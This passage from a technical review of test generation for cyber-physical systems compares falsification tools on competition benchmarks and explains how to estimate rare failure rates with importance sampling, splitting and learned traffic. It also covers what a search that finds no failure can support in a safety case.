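On AT2, random sampling needed fewer simulations than any of the four tools in the table, and ForeSee failed three times. On AT1, random sampling never succeeded. The same generator could therefore look useless or essential in a paper that tested only one of these requirements, depending on which one. The competition's validator did not confirm FalCAuN's violations of CC4.

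CRLFal and GLLMPro, the two new entrants, ran their searches only in the prescribed format:

| Requirement | Random | CRLFal | ForeSee | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 (speed limit) | 0 | 10 (30.7) | 8 (472.6) | 10 (1) |
| AT54 (fourth gear) | 10 (47.9) | 10 (23.3) | 10 (40.4) | 10 (161) |
| CC5 (gaps between cars) | 10 (37.4) | 10 (4.5) | 10 (52.2) | 7 (250.9) |
| PM (pacemaker) | 6 (575.8) | no result | 0 | 10 (4.8) |

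PM requires a pacemaker to produce between 8 and 15 paces in ten seconds while the requested heart rate changes. GLLMPro, which uses a language model to generate inputs, was by far the best tool on this requirement but did worse than random sampling on AT54 and CC5. CRLFal, the reinforcement learning tool, did well on all three requirements it was run on here.

The 2026 results alone understate what existing tools can do because FReaK did not enter that year. No 2026 entrant violated SC, which requires a steam condenser's pressure to stay between 87 and 87.5 during the last five seconds of a 35-second simulation. In 2025, FReaK violated it in all ten runs, after 45 simulations on average in the free format. In a table that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compiled from the 2025 results, FReaK was the best competition tool on 20 of 21 requirements in that format.

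Khandait and colleagues found that no tool had a definitive advantage in 2026, and they advise engineers to choose according to their own needs.

### Counting the failed runs

The averages in both tables leave out failed runs, which can make an unreliable tool look efficient. On CC4, ATheNA failed in eight of its ten runs and ForeSee in only two, and each failure used up the whole budget. Yet their averages look close, at 618 simulations for ATheNA and 523 for ForeSee.

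A fairer figure divides all the simulations by the number of successes. If F is the falsification rate, the share of runs that find a counterexample, S the average number of simulations in successful runs and B the budget, then

simulations per success = S + B × (1 − F) / F

ATheNA needs 618 + 1,500 × 0.8/0.2 = 6,618 simulations per success, and ForeSee needs 522.8 + 1,500 × 0.2/0.8, or about 898. ATheNA's total is more than seven times ForeSee's, although 618 is only 18% more than 522.8. By the same calculation, GLLMPro needs about 894 simulations per success on CC5, 24 times as many as random sampling. On the pacemaker, random sampling needs about 1,576, over 300 times as many as GLLMPro.

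The formula also depends on the budget, which differed between tools. CRLFal stopped after 100 simulations. In the prescribed format, it violated CC4 in eight of ten runs, after 43.6 simulations on average, so it used about 69 simulations per success. It is unknown whether the two failed runs would have succeeded with 1,400 more. ConBO-LS, the algorithm that Ψ-TaLiRo used, had a total of 1,500 simulations for all the requirements on a model. On the transmission, ten requirements shared that budget, so its failure on AT1 in the free format is weaker evidence than a failure by a tool that spent 1,500 simulations on AT1 alone.

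A survival curve gives the share of runs that still have no counterexample after each number of simulations t, which shows more than any single average. The generative-models paper borrows this method from medical statistics, where the curve shows how many patients are still alive. The method keeps failed runs and treats them as needing more simulations than the budget allowed. If every failed run used the full budget, the curve ends at 1 − F. A curve that drops early and then stays flat suggests that the tester should restart the search sooner. The log-rank test can check whether two generators' curves differ by more than chance.

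Ten runs give only rough estimates of the falsification rate and the average number of simulations. If eight of the ten succeed, the true falsification rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%, and if two succeed, from 3% to 56%. When random sampling rarely succeeds, the number of simulations it needs varies from run to run by about as much as its average, so an average over ten runs has a standard error of nearly a third of its value. The difference on AT2 between random sampling's 7.6 simulations and ConBO-LS's 9.7 is therefore not evidence that either needs fewer. ConBO-LS also starts by sampling 100 points, so it had probably not begun to optimise when it found those violations.

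The two years' results illustrate this variation. ForeSee violated AT6a in every run in both years, but its average rose from 57 simulations to 108, even though the reports describe its settings in the same words. That increase could be chance. ARIsTEO went from ten successes to none on AT6c in the free format, again with the same description. Chance can't explain that drop, so either an unreported setting changed or one of the results is wrong.

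### Help from engineers and gaps in the results

Some tools also had help from people who had studied the benchmarks. ATheNA minimises a weighted average of the usual robustness score and a score that an engineer writes by hand. Its developers reverse-engineered the model to write a score for each requirement. For AT6b, the handwritten score favours an average throttle near 45%. For AT51 and AT54, they gave the robustness score no weight, so only the handwritten score guided the search.

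This guidance had mixed results. In the prescribed format, ATheNA found a violation of the pacemaker requirement in all ten runs, after 130 simulations on average, while random sampling did so in six. But on AT6b in the free format, ATheNA succeeded in eight runs and random sampling in all ten. ATheNA's score for AT1 correctly favours high throttle and low brake, but ATheNA never found a violation. Perhaps its optimiser, simulated annealing, seldom reached the exact extremes needed to violate AT1.

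An engineer who knows a system well should use that knowledge, but the competition results then depend on the engineer as well as the tool. The competition also does not count the time spent writing the scores, and Khandait and colleagues acknowledge that tuning a tool for each experiment can take a lot of time.

The competition allowed partial entries, so many results are missing. For example, GLLMPro has no result for CC4, and CRLFal has none for the magnet or the pacemaker. A missing result may mean that the tool could not handle the requirement or that its developers did not have time to try. Counting first places would favour a tool whose developers submitted only its best results, so a tester should compare two tools only on requirements that both attempted.

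CRLFal and FlexiFal support only the prescribed format, and their free-format results are copied from it. ForeSee's results for the transmission and the line of cars are also identical in both formats. The rules allow this because the free format permits the constant segments that ForeSee uses, but matching results do not show that a tool can handle both formats. Ψ-TaLiRo's results date from 2025. That year's report also gives FlexiFal averages of 4,000 to 7,000 simulations on three requirements, so some runs must have exceeded the limit of 1,500.

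### Small, familiar benchmarks

The benchmarks are small. In the prescribed format, a test consists of 12 numbers for the transmission and 40 for the line of cars. The transmission benchmark is also old enough that developers have had time to adapt their tools to it.

In 2025, the organisers added five synthetic benchmarks, SB1 to SB5, partly because the field has so few. A program called FalBenchGen generates each one by producing input and output signals that satisfy an STL formula, then training a neural network on those signals. The network serves as the system under test. Each benchmark has one or two inputs between 0 and 1 and runs for 24 seconds.

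Generated benchmarks can vary the structure of the requirement, and their creators can produce new ones after developers have tuned their tools to the old ones. The signal names b<sub>1</sub> and b<sub>2</sub> also give a language model no clues about what the signals represent physically. But a network trained on artificial signals may not behave like a car or an aircraft, so a tool that succeeds on the network may not succeed on either of those. No tool violated SB2 in 2025 or 2026, so it is an interesting challenge but does not yet distinguish between tools.

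### What the scores leave out

A competition run ends at its first counterexample. Exceeding the speed limit by 0.2 counts as much as exceeding it by 20, and a tool that would find the same defect every time scores as well as one that would find many. *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (2024) treats variety as a separate problem. Its goal is to train a generator that samples evenly from all failing inputs instead of returning one. To compare generators on variety, a tester should let each one use its full budget and then count the distinct causes of the failures.

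The results also do not show how realistic a tool's inputs are, for example how often a real driver would produce them. Studies of driving-scenario generators evaluate realism more often than any other quality, according to the 2025 survey, but they seldom use the same baselines.

The competition's models also don't include a full driving stack, with cameras, object detection, prediction and planning. Such a system has many more inputs, takes longer to simulate and may respond differently each time the same test is run. A tool's rank on the transmission model is therefore weak evidence of how well it would test a full driving stack.

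### Choosing a generator

Random sampling should come first unless each simulation is very slow, and the tester can reuse its runs to fit a surrogate. Adding the corners of the input ranges takes little effort and would catch failures like AT1's. If neither finds a violation, the choice depends on the system:

| Situation | Generator to try | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Fast simulations, continuous signals | An optimiser such as ForeSee or Breach | It can stall where the robustness score is flat |
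| Simulations that take minutes or hours | A surrogate-based tool such as FReaK or ARIsTEO | The surrogate may not fit the system |
| Slow simulations, inputs with familiar physical names | A language model, with some random tests | Names may not reveal what causes the failure |
| Many requirements on one system | A learned Mealy machine, as in FalCAuN | It needs a short list of input values |
| Gears, modes or other discrete behaviour | A learned Mealy machine, or CRLFal if timing is too fine for one | Both can need many simulations |
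| A trained policy and a reliable MDP of its surroundings | Importance-driven testing | Its guarantee holds only for the MDP |
| A known probability for each disturbance | Adaptive stress testing | It tends to find one kind of failure |

To decide whether a simulation is slow enough to justify a more elaborate generator, the tester can estimate the total time:

total time = set-up time + number of simulations × (time per simulation + time to propose each input)

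On AT6b, the stronger language model that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested finishes before random sampling if each simulation takes longer than about 1.6 seconds, ignoring set-up. The model's fees could still make random sampling the better choice when a simulation takes a few seconds.

The number of requirements can matter more than simulation time when choosing a generator, because the tester can reuse one learned Mealy machine for many related requirements. Waga also points out that if the search fails, the tester still has the machine, which could help explain the failure. An ordinary optimiser leaves only a list of runs and their scores.

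If several rows of the table apply, a team can try the candidate generators on an older version of its own controller that has a known defect. Each generator should get at least 20 runs and the same budget, which should include any simulations used for training and tuning. The people who set up the generators should not know what the defect is, or they may steer the search towards it. The team should repeat the trial with a few different defects, because a generator that quickly finds a braking fault may be poor at finding a lane-changing fault.

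## Estimating how likely a rare failure is

A good test generator finds failures quickly, but the share of its runs that fail is almost useless for estimating how often the system would fail in operation. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a commercial planner for self-driving trucks. In their simulated scene, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck while sensor noise shifts where the truck perceives that vehicle to be. The truck had no collisions in 2,000 runs with noise drawn at random from the assumed distribution. With the same truck and scene, it crashed in 94.6% of 300 runs when adaptive stress testing chose the noise, and in 3.1% of runs with a second search method.

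To estimate a failure rate, the tester has to draw scenarios from the nominal distribution, or from another distribution and correct for the difference. *PART-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) estimates the share of the input space that leads to failure. That share equals the failure rate only if every permitted input is equally likely.

### What plain random testing can support

If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

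(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so the bound is p ≈ 3/n.

The truck's 2,000 runs without a failure therefore support a failure rate below 0.15%, or about one in 670 cut-ins. To support a rate below one in a million, a tester needs about 3 million tests without a failure. Running that many 20-second scenarios one at a time in real time takes about 694 days. A single failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of tests.

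But random tests can run in parallel, so money may matter more than time. Each of the truck's random runs took about 47 seconds. At the cloud price of $1.20 an hour that Warner and colleagues use, 3 million runs would cost about $47,000. A truck maker can afford that for one scene and one version of the software. Testing 50 scenes on a new version every month would cost about $28 million a year.

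Measuring a rate takes more runs than bounding it, because the tester has to see failures. The relative standard error of a plain random estimate is

√((1 − p) / (np))

which is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of failures seen. For a true rate of 10<sup>−4</sup> and an error of 10%, n is about a million. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the general rule that a rate of 10<sup>−r</sup> takes 10<sup>r+2</sup> samples. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, wanted 1,000 genuine failures of a simulated lunar lander that fails about once in 1.8 million landings. They ran 2 billion simulations, which would have taken one processor core 520 days.

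### Making failures common and correcting for it

Importance sampling draws scenarios from a distribution in which failures are common, then gives each failure a weight to correct for this. Let p(x) be the nominal probability density of scenario x, and q(x) its density in the distribution the tester samples from, known as the proposal. Let F(x) be 1 if the system fails in x and 0 otherwise. The failure probability is

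P = ∫ F(x) p(x) dx = ∫ F(x) [p(x)/q(x)] q(x) dx

The second integral is the average of F(x) p(x)/q(x) when x comes from q. The tester can therefore draw n scenarios from q, run them, and compute

estimate = (1/n) Σ F(x<sub>i</sub>) w(x<sub>i</sub>), where w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

A failing scenario that is 1,000 times as likely under q as under p counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is right on average as long as q can produce every failing scenario that p can.

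Suppose the true failure rate is 0.0001, and the proposal makes the system fail in 10% of runs, with every failure having the same weight. That weight must be 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001. In 900 runs the tester expects 90 failures, which give an estimate of 90 × 0.001/900 = 0.0001. The relative standard error is √(0.9/(0.1 × 900)), or 10%. Plain sampling needs about a million runs for the same precision.

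In practice, the weights vary. If 89 of the 90 failures had a weight of 0.0005 and the last had 0.0455, the estimate would be the same, but half of it would come from a single run. A common check is the effective number of failures, (Σw)²/Σw², which here is about 4 instead of 90. Long scenarios make the problem worse because a scenario's weight is the product of the weights of its steps. If p exceeds q by 5% at each of 200 steps, the weight is about 17,000.

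The ideal proposal would produce only failures, in their natural proportions. Corso and colleagues point out that constructing it requires already knowing P, so practical methods approximate it. The cross-entropy method samples some scenarios, fits a simple distribution to those closest to failure, samples from that distribution, and repeats. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) and *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) use a surrogate model to decide where to sample. If the tester still runs every sampled scenario on the system under test, a poor surrogate makes the estimate noisier without shifting its average. Counterexamples from a directed search also show where the proposal should put its samples.

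### The failure type that the sampler never visits

Suppose the example has two types of failure, braking too late and changing lanes too early, each with a probability of 0.00005. The proposal produces only late-braking failures, again in 10% of runs. After 900 runs, the estimate is about 0.00005 with a reported error of 10%, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.00004 to 0.00006. The true rate is 0.0001, but more runs would only narrow the interval around 0.00005.

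*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves that this can happen even with a proposal that can produce every failure. In one case its theorem covers, a system fails when a normally distributed error exceeds four standard deviations in either direction, which has a probability of about 0.000063. The tester samples from a bell curve centred on +4. A sample below −4 would get a weight of more than 26 billion, which keeps the estimate correct on average, but such a sample occurs only about once in 1.6 quadrillion draws. In practice the estimate settles at 0.000032, about half the true value, and the usual error statistics don't reveal the problem.

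Learned proposals can also get the proportions of different failures wrong in less extreme ways. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares generated collisions with collisions from plain random simulation. In one driving scene, the cross-entropy method produced too few collisions in two regions and too many of a rare kind between them.

A partial safeguard is to draw some scenarios from the nominal distribution. If a tenth of the scenarios are drawn this way, no weight can exceed 10. Such limits help derive error bounds that hold for a finite number of samples. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) seek bounds of this kind in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*. With this mix, however, only 90 of the 900 runs would be nominal, and the chance that they include a lane-change failure is under half a percent.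 Unless the tester can assume something about where failures lie, the 3/n rule requires 60,000 nominal runs to rule out an unseen failure type whose probability exceeds 0.00005.

Arief and colleagues assume that any scenario more extreme than a failing one also fails. A learned classifier can then outline a region that contains every failure, and the probability of that region is an upper bound on P. A weak classifier makes the bound too high but never too low. Many controllers violate this assumption, though. The car in the earlier example failed to brake for a flickering obstacle but braked for a continuous one, which is the more extreme input.

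### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Multilevel splitting needs no proposal. It breaks a rare event into a sequence of more common ones, such as coming within 10 metres of another car, then 5, then 2, then touching it. If each stage has a one in ten chance given the one before, a collision has a probability of 10<sup>−4</sup>. The method works like this:

1. Run N random scenarios and record the lowest robustness in each.
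2. Set a level that some of the runs fall below, and discard the others.
3. Replace each discarded run with a copy of a surviving one up to the moment it crossed the level, then simulate the rest with new random events.
4. Repeat with lower levels until the level reaches failure.
5. Multiply together the shares of runs that survived each stage.

With four stages, each having a one-in-ten chance of being reached from the one before, estimating the failure probability with a 10% error takes about 3,600 runs per stage, or 14,400 in all, if the copies behave like independent runs. The copies are usually not fully independent, because they share their early history.

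Robustness is convenient for defining levels because the monitor already computes it. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) measures danger by the shortest time to collision during a run, which could also define levels. The best score would be the probability of failing from the current state. A learned model can approximate this probability, and a model checker can compute it if the tester has a small enough MDP. An inaccurate score wastes runs, but the final stage still counts only failures of the system under test.

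Copying a run partway through works only if new random events can change its ending. If the scenario is fixed at the start, the tester can instead make small random changes to a surviving scenario and keep the changed versions that stay below the level. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) combines this kind of splitting with adaptive importance sampling. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) does the same for systems with several types of failure.

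In *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024) used STL robustness as the level for a simulated car changing lanes on a highway. The random events were errors in the car's lidar-based obstacle detector. They estimated how often the car would break each of four traffic rules and compared the estimates with results from 100,000 random simulations.

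| Rule | Reference | Splitting | Cross-entropy importance sampling | 250 random runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 0.91% | 0.88% | 0.0007% | 1.2% |
| No unnecessary braking | 0.20% | 0.15% | almost 0 | 0 |
| Do not hold up traffic | 0.36% | 0.47% | almost 0 | 0 |
| Do not outpace traffic on the left | 0.0048% | 0.035% | 0 | 0 |

Splitting came close to the reference estimates on the first three rules. On the fourth, its estimate was about seven times the reference, but that reference rests on only about five violations. Importance sampling's estimates were far too low on every rule. On the third rule, its proposal distribution produced more violations as training went on while the estimated probability fell, so it was probably concentrating on a few very unlikely violations.

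The comparison with 250 random runs overstates the advantage of splitting. Splitting also began with 250 runs but replaced 25 of them at each stage, so reaching a probability of 10<sup>−4</sup> takes about 87 stages and 2,200 additional partial simulations.

Splitting can also stop working when all the surviving runs have the same robustness, because it then has no basis for choosing which to discard. Innes and Ramamoorthy found that this happened too often on the rarest rule when they discarded too few or too many runs per stage. Requirements about gears, where robustness is often flat, would probably cause the same problem. When a failure gives no early sign, the first stages may also discard the runs that were about to fail. For example, if a pedestrian steps out from behind a truck, the distance to the nearest visible hazard stays large until the last second.

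### Training traffic to be dangerous at the right moments

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) introduced dense reinforcement learning, the best-known use of learning for this problem in driving, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They trained the simulated traffic around a self-driving car to act as the proposal. Most vehicles behave as they do in recorded driving most of the time, but at critical moments a neural network sets the probability that the most dangerous nearby vehicle makes a hostile move, such as cutting in.

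This keeps the weights from becoming extreme because p and q differ at only a few steps. Suppose real drivers cut in dangerously at one in 10,000 such moments, and the trained traffic does so at one in ten. A cut-in then has a weight of 0.001, and every step where the traffic behaves normally has a weight of 1 or slightly more.

Crashes are so rare that ordinary reinforcement learning had almost nothing to learn from. Feng and colleagues therefore kept only the states in which a crash could happen soon and joined them together. For 400-metre drives on a two-lane highway, this removed 99.8% of the time steps from the training data. The reward penalised crashes with large weights because large weights make the estimate noisy. The researchers also used a fixed policy to gather training data. When they let that policy change along with the one they were training, crashes became more frequent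 but the estimated crash rate was too low.

On those highway drives, the car crashed in about 0.3% of tests with the trained traffic and in 0.000016% with natural traffic. Estimating the natural crash rate to within 30% took 91,000 tests on average with the trained traffic, about 2,100 times fewer than the 190 million needed with natural traffic. The researchers also put a real car on two test tracks, where it reacted to virtual traffic. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. They calculated that natural traffic would have required more than 20 million tests.

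These counts appear to leave out the simulations used for training, though the same trained traffic also worked for a second driving model. The researchers checked the highway estimate against 234 million natural simulations, which at that crash rate contain only about 37 crashes. That is enough to roughly confirm the overall rate, but not the rate of each crash type. The 156 track tests could easily miss a type of crash that the trained traffic rarely produces. The traffic model covered only road layout and moving vehicles, so the estimates do not include failures caused by weather.

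### Learning the whole range of failures

More recent work uses diffusion models to generate many kinds of failure instead of one. Delecki and colleagues start with random disturbances, such as sensor noise, and train a diffusion model to generate disturbances for a requested level of robustness. They then request lower robustness than the model has produced so far, test the new disturbances in simulation, retrain the model on the most dangerous ones, and repeat until enough of the generated disturbances cause failures.

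The researchers tested the diffusion model on an F-16's ground-collision avoidance system, with noise described by 1,200 numbers per flight. Under random noise, the aircraft crashes about once in 9,000 flights. After training, 69% of the model's samples caused a crash. Its coverage, the share of genuine failures that have a similar generated one, was 98%, compared with 34% for the cross-entropy method and 0.2% for adaptive stress testing.

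High coverage reduces the risk of missing a failure type, but it does not give a failure rate. To estimate the rate, the tester needs q(x) for each sample, which a diffusion model does not supply directly because it builds a sample through many small steps. Delecki and colleagues mention that such models could be used to compute likelihoods, but they took their failure probabilities from plain random simulation. Measuring coverage also requires the real failures found in those simulations, so it is hard to do for a system that fails too rarely for random simulation to find any.

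The truck is such a system. Warner and colleagues used this as their second search method, and after 1,000 training runs it caused nine collisions in 300 tests. In four of the nine, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the collision. The researchers had limited simulation time, so longer training might have helped. The failures found by searching can guide engineers to weaknesses in the planner, but only the 2,000 failure-free random runs provide evidence about the planner's failure rate.

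### The nominal distribution is the weakest input

All these estimates depend on p(x), which testers usually know less well than anything else in the calculation. They may take it from recorded driving, sensor logs or a specification. Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, select test cases from a very large study of everyday driving. Innes and Ramamoorthy trained their model of lidar errors on 65,500 detection records to predict errors from an obstacle's position, size and visibility. Scher, Sadraddini and colleagues (2023), in *Ensuring Reliable Robot Task Performance through Probabilistic Rare-Event Verification and Synthesis*, estimate the probability of violating an STL requirement. Their method needs a known noise distribution that does not depend on the system's state, so it cannot handle a detector that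 gets worse with distance.

Warner and colleagues assumed the largest errors that a sensor specification might allow, rather than measuring the truck's sensor noise. They argue that a sensor meeting the specification should be at least as safe. This is a sensible way to avoid an expensive measurement, but smaller errors are not always safer. Their formula also does not link the error at one moment to the error a moment before, so it can underestimate how likely long runs of similar errors are, as with the missed pedestrians mentioned earlier.

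Recorded data have a different weakness, which is that they contain few extreme events. In *Evaluation Uncertainty in Data-Driven Self-Driving Testing*, Huang, Arief and colleagues (2019) fitted their traffic model to 12,304 recorded lane changes. By the 3/n rule, a manoeuvre that never appears among them could still occur as often as once in 4,100 lane changes. That is more frequent than the failure in the earlier example, at once in 10,000 scenarios. Beyond the range of the data, the probabilities come entirely from the shape of the fitted curve.

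Small mistakes in that curve can greatly change the estimated failure probability. Suppose a system fails when a normally distributed error exceeds 5, and the tester believes the standard deviation is 1. The tester will calculate a failure probability of about 2.9 × 10<sup>−7</sup>. If the standard deviation is really 1.1, the true probability is nearly ten times as high. If the standard deviation is 1 but the errors follow a heavier-tailed curve, Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, the probability is about 2,300 times as high.

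Huang and colleagues used the same threshold to test how often standard 95% intervals contain the true failure probability. They drew data from the true bell curve, estimated its mean and standard deviation, and then estimated the failure probability by importance sampling. Intervals that accounted only for simulation error contained the true probability in 1.8% of repetitions with 100 data points, and in 19% with 10,000. Intervals that also accounted for uncertainty in the fit contained it about 95% of the time, but with 100 data points their average width was 46 times the probability itself. These wider intervals still depend on the tester having chosen the right type of curve.

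A tester can check how sensitive the estimate is to the traffic model without running new simulations. Huang and colleagues refit the model to resampled data many times, and for each refit they multiply the weight of every saved run by p<sub>new</sub>(x)/p<sub>old</sub>(x). Suppose 60 of the 90 equally weighted failures in the earlier example began with another driver braking hard. If hard braking is twice as common as the tester assumed, those 60 weights double, and the estimate rises from 0.0001 to about 0.00017. Reweighting works only for changes that the saved runs cover, so if the new distribution makes an untested scenario likely, the tester has to simulate it.

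The team should report a failure rate with its unit. A rate of 0.0001 per cut-in, with a cut-in every ten miles, means one failure in 100,000 miles. The team should also separate simulation error from uncertainty about the nominal distribution. For example, it might report a rate of 0.0001 per cut-in, with a range of 0.00008 to 0.00012 from simulation error alone, a range of 0.00005 to 0.0003 from refitting the traffic model, and a rate of 0.002 with a heavier tail for braking, which is based on 14 recorded events. If 0.002 would be unacceptable, the team should spend its remaining budget on recording more hard braking, because more simulations would narrow only the range from simulation error.

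## What can be concluded when no failure is found

Many searches end without a counterexample, and someone then has to write down what that means. A directed search can't supply a failure rate, but it can still support a claim in a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The possible claims run roughly from weakest to strongest:

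| Claim | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| A particular search found no violation within its budget | Only that the records are correct |
| The tests covered the input space at a stated resolution | To infer safety between tests, robustness must change slowly as the input changes |
| Violations take up at most a stated share of the input space | Uniform random tests, or a statistical model that fits the robustness well |
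| The system behaves like a learned model that meets the requirement | The system is deterministic and has at most a stated number of states |
| A model of the system meets the requirement for every permitted input | The model allows everything the real system can do |
| A model containing the actual controller meets the requirement | The same, but only for the machine and its surroundings |

The order is approximate, since a proof about a poor model can be worth less than a good random sample.

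### The budget and nothing more

Adimoolam, Dang and colleagues (2017), in *Classification and Coverage-Based Falsification for Embedded Control Systems*, say that black-box testing allows no conclusion about correctness when it finds no bugs. The 2026 competition results for AT1, the speed limit problem, support this. In the free input format, random sampling, ARIsTEO and ATheNA found no violation with a combined budget of 45,000 simulations, although the car breaks the limit whenever the driver holds the throttle fully open.

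When a search finds no failure, a tester can make that result more informative by planting defects in a copy of the system and running the same search on it with the same budget. If the search finds 18 of 20 planted defects, it can find defects of that kind, but it may still be poor at finding others.

### Covering the input space

A coverage measure describes how thoroughly the tests fill a space. Dispersion measures the largest gap between tests. Grid coverage divides the space into equal cells and counts those that contain a test. Star discrepancy measures how evenly the tests are spread. It is the largest difference between a box's share of the tests and its share of the volume, among all boxes within the space that share one chosen corner with it.

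These measures become much less useful as the number of inputs grows. With ten cells along each of ten inputs, the grid has 10<sup>10</sup> cells, and 1,500 tests can occupy at most 0.000015% of them. Dispersion has the same problem. If every permitted input were within a distance r of some test in all ten coordinates, cubes of side 2r around the tests would fill the whole space. Taking each input's range as 1, this requires

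1,500 × (2r)<sup>10</sup> ≥ 1

so r is at least 0.24. However the tester places the 1,500 tests, some permitted input differs from each of them by about a quarter of the range or more in at least one coordinate. Star discrepancy can look good even when there are gaps, because an empty box with a millionth of the volume adds a difference of only a millionth.

Adimoolam and colleagues use a logarithmic version of grid coverage:

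cell occupancy = log(occupied cells) / log(all cells)

The coverage measure uses logarithms to keep the numbers in a manageable range. For 1,500 occupied cells out of 10<sup>10</sup>, the result is 0.32. This is fine for guiding a search, but a reader who saw "32% coverage" in a safety case would probably think the tests had covered a third of the space.

Testing every cell once can still miss a failure. Suppose the failing region is half as wide as its cell in each of the ten inputs. It fills (1/2)<sup>10</sup>, or 1/1,024, of the cell, so a single random test there misses it 99.9% of the time. Adimoolam and colleagues prove that a search that keeps entering new cells will eventually find a violation if the cells are small enough. Their proof requires that the outputs change continuously with the inputs and that behaviours close enough to the violation also fail. The tester does not know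 how small the cells must be, and a gear change can break the continuity.

Tests that cover the input space can prove that no failure exists if there is a known limit on how fast robustness changes. Suppose that changing any or all of the inputs by up to 1% of their ranges changes the robustness by at most 1, and that every test had a robustness of at least 5. Each test then rules out violations wherever every input is within 5% of its tested value. This region is a cube a tenth of the range wide, so filling the space takes at least 100 tests for two inputs and 10<sup>10</sup> for ten.

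Some tools measure coverage of the system's states instead of its inputs. Adimoolam and colleagues point out that state information is hard to obtain from large industrial models, and that a search may waste time trying to reach states the system can never enter. Software teams also use code coverage, such as the share of program statements that the tests executed. *Falsification of Signal-Based Specifications for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lidén Eddeland, 2019) describes code coverage as a way to guide testing. A defect can remain even when code coverage is complete. In the earlier example of a car that brakes on the second of two consecutive obstacle reports, a run with two obstacle reports and then a clear report could execute every statement without revealing that the car never brakes for a flickering detection.

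### Part-X and the share of inputs that fail

Pedrielli and colleagues developed Part-X to estimate what share of the input space violates a requirement, even when the search has found no violation. With the settings from the 2026 competition, it works roughly like this:

1. Run about 20 tests spread across a region, then about 20 more where low robustness seems likely.
2. Fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the robustness of every untested input and gives a standard deviation for each prediction.
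3. Find the lowest value of the prediction minus 1.96 standard deviations, and the highest value of the prediction plus 1.96 standard deviations.
4. If the lowest value is above zero, label the region satisfying. If the highest is below zero, label it violating. Otherwise, cut the region in two and repeat.

Part-X keeps running some tests in labelled regions and can remove their labels. It stops when every region is labelled or too small to divide, or after 2,000 simulations. It then uses its Gaussian processes to estimate the share of inputs that cause failure, which the paper calls the falsification volume.

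The theory assumes that robustness is smooth within each region and that the Gaussian process's settings, such as how quickly robustness varies, are known. It also assumes that the first tests in a region produce a model that passes cross-validation.

In the paper's test on the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system, Part-X estimated that 0.0687% of the inputs led to a crash from a height of 2,300 feet, close to the 0.0679% found with 250,000 random simulations. From 2,338 feet, where crashes were much rarer, Part-X found a crash in 35 of 50 runs, while random sampling found one in 15.

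The competition results are much less reassuring. Khandait and colleagues publish Part-X's 95% bounds but do not analyse them in depth. A simple check is to compare the bounds with the share of uniform random samples that fail, which is the number of violations found divided by the total number of simulations, including those in unsuccessful runs. The table uses the prescribed input format (the F-16 problem has only one).

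| Requirement | Part-X runs that found a violation | Part-X bounds on the failing share | Estimate from random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCx (gaps between all five cars) | 10 of 10 | 0 to 0 | 0.07% |
| AT52 (second gear) | 10 of 10 | 0 to 0 | 1.3% |
| F-16 (hitting the ground) | 0 of 10 | 0 to 0 | 0.7% |
| CC4 (gap between the last two cars) | 0 of 10 | 0 to 0 | no violation in 15,000 simulations |
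| AT6b (speed without high revs) | 10 of 10 | 3.4% to 19.7% | 0.2% |
| AT51 (first gear) | 10 of 10 | 22% to 59% | 5% |

On CCx, Part-X found violations in every run but still reported an upper bound of zero on the volume of violating inputs. In the free format, it found violations in nine of ten runs and again reported an upper bound of zero. These results do not strictly contradict each other, because an isolated violating point has no volume, but random sampling would not keep finding violations if their volume were zero. Part-X also errs in the other direction on AT6b and AT51, where even its lower bound is several times the estimate from random sampling.

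This is probably partly because, in the paper, Part-X computes the interval from the spread of the estimates over repeated runs. If every run estimates zero, the interval is zero to zero, however wrong the estimates are. The interval doesn't reflect any error that all the runs share.

Those zeros can occur because the predicted failing region is very small. A CCx test consists of 40 numbers. Suppose the Gaussian process predicts failure only for inputs that differ from an observed violation by at most 10% of the range in every coordinate. The region around that violation fills at most 0.2<sup>40</sup>, or about 10<sup>−28</sup>, of the space, so an estimate based on sampled points would almost certainly be zero. The real failing region is far larger, presumably because only a few of the 40 numbers matter. Cutting the space into smaller regions doesn't help much either. At 20 or more simulations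 per region, a budget of 2,000 simulations allows at most 100 regions, and halving the ranges of just seven of the 40 inputs would create 128.

Rounding alone cannot explain the zeros, because the competition's table includes values as small as 0.0027%. On AT52, the smoothness assumption is a more likely cause, since robustness jumps when the gear changes. The F-16 result is harder to explain because that problem has only three inputs, and Part-X may have run on a different version of the aircraft model.

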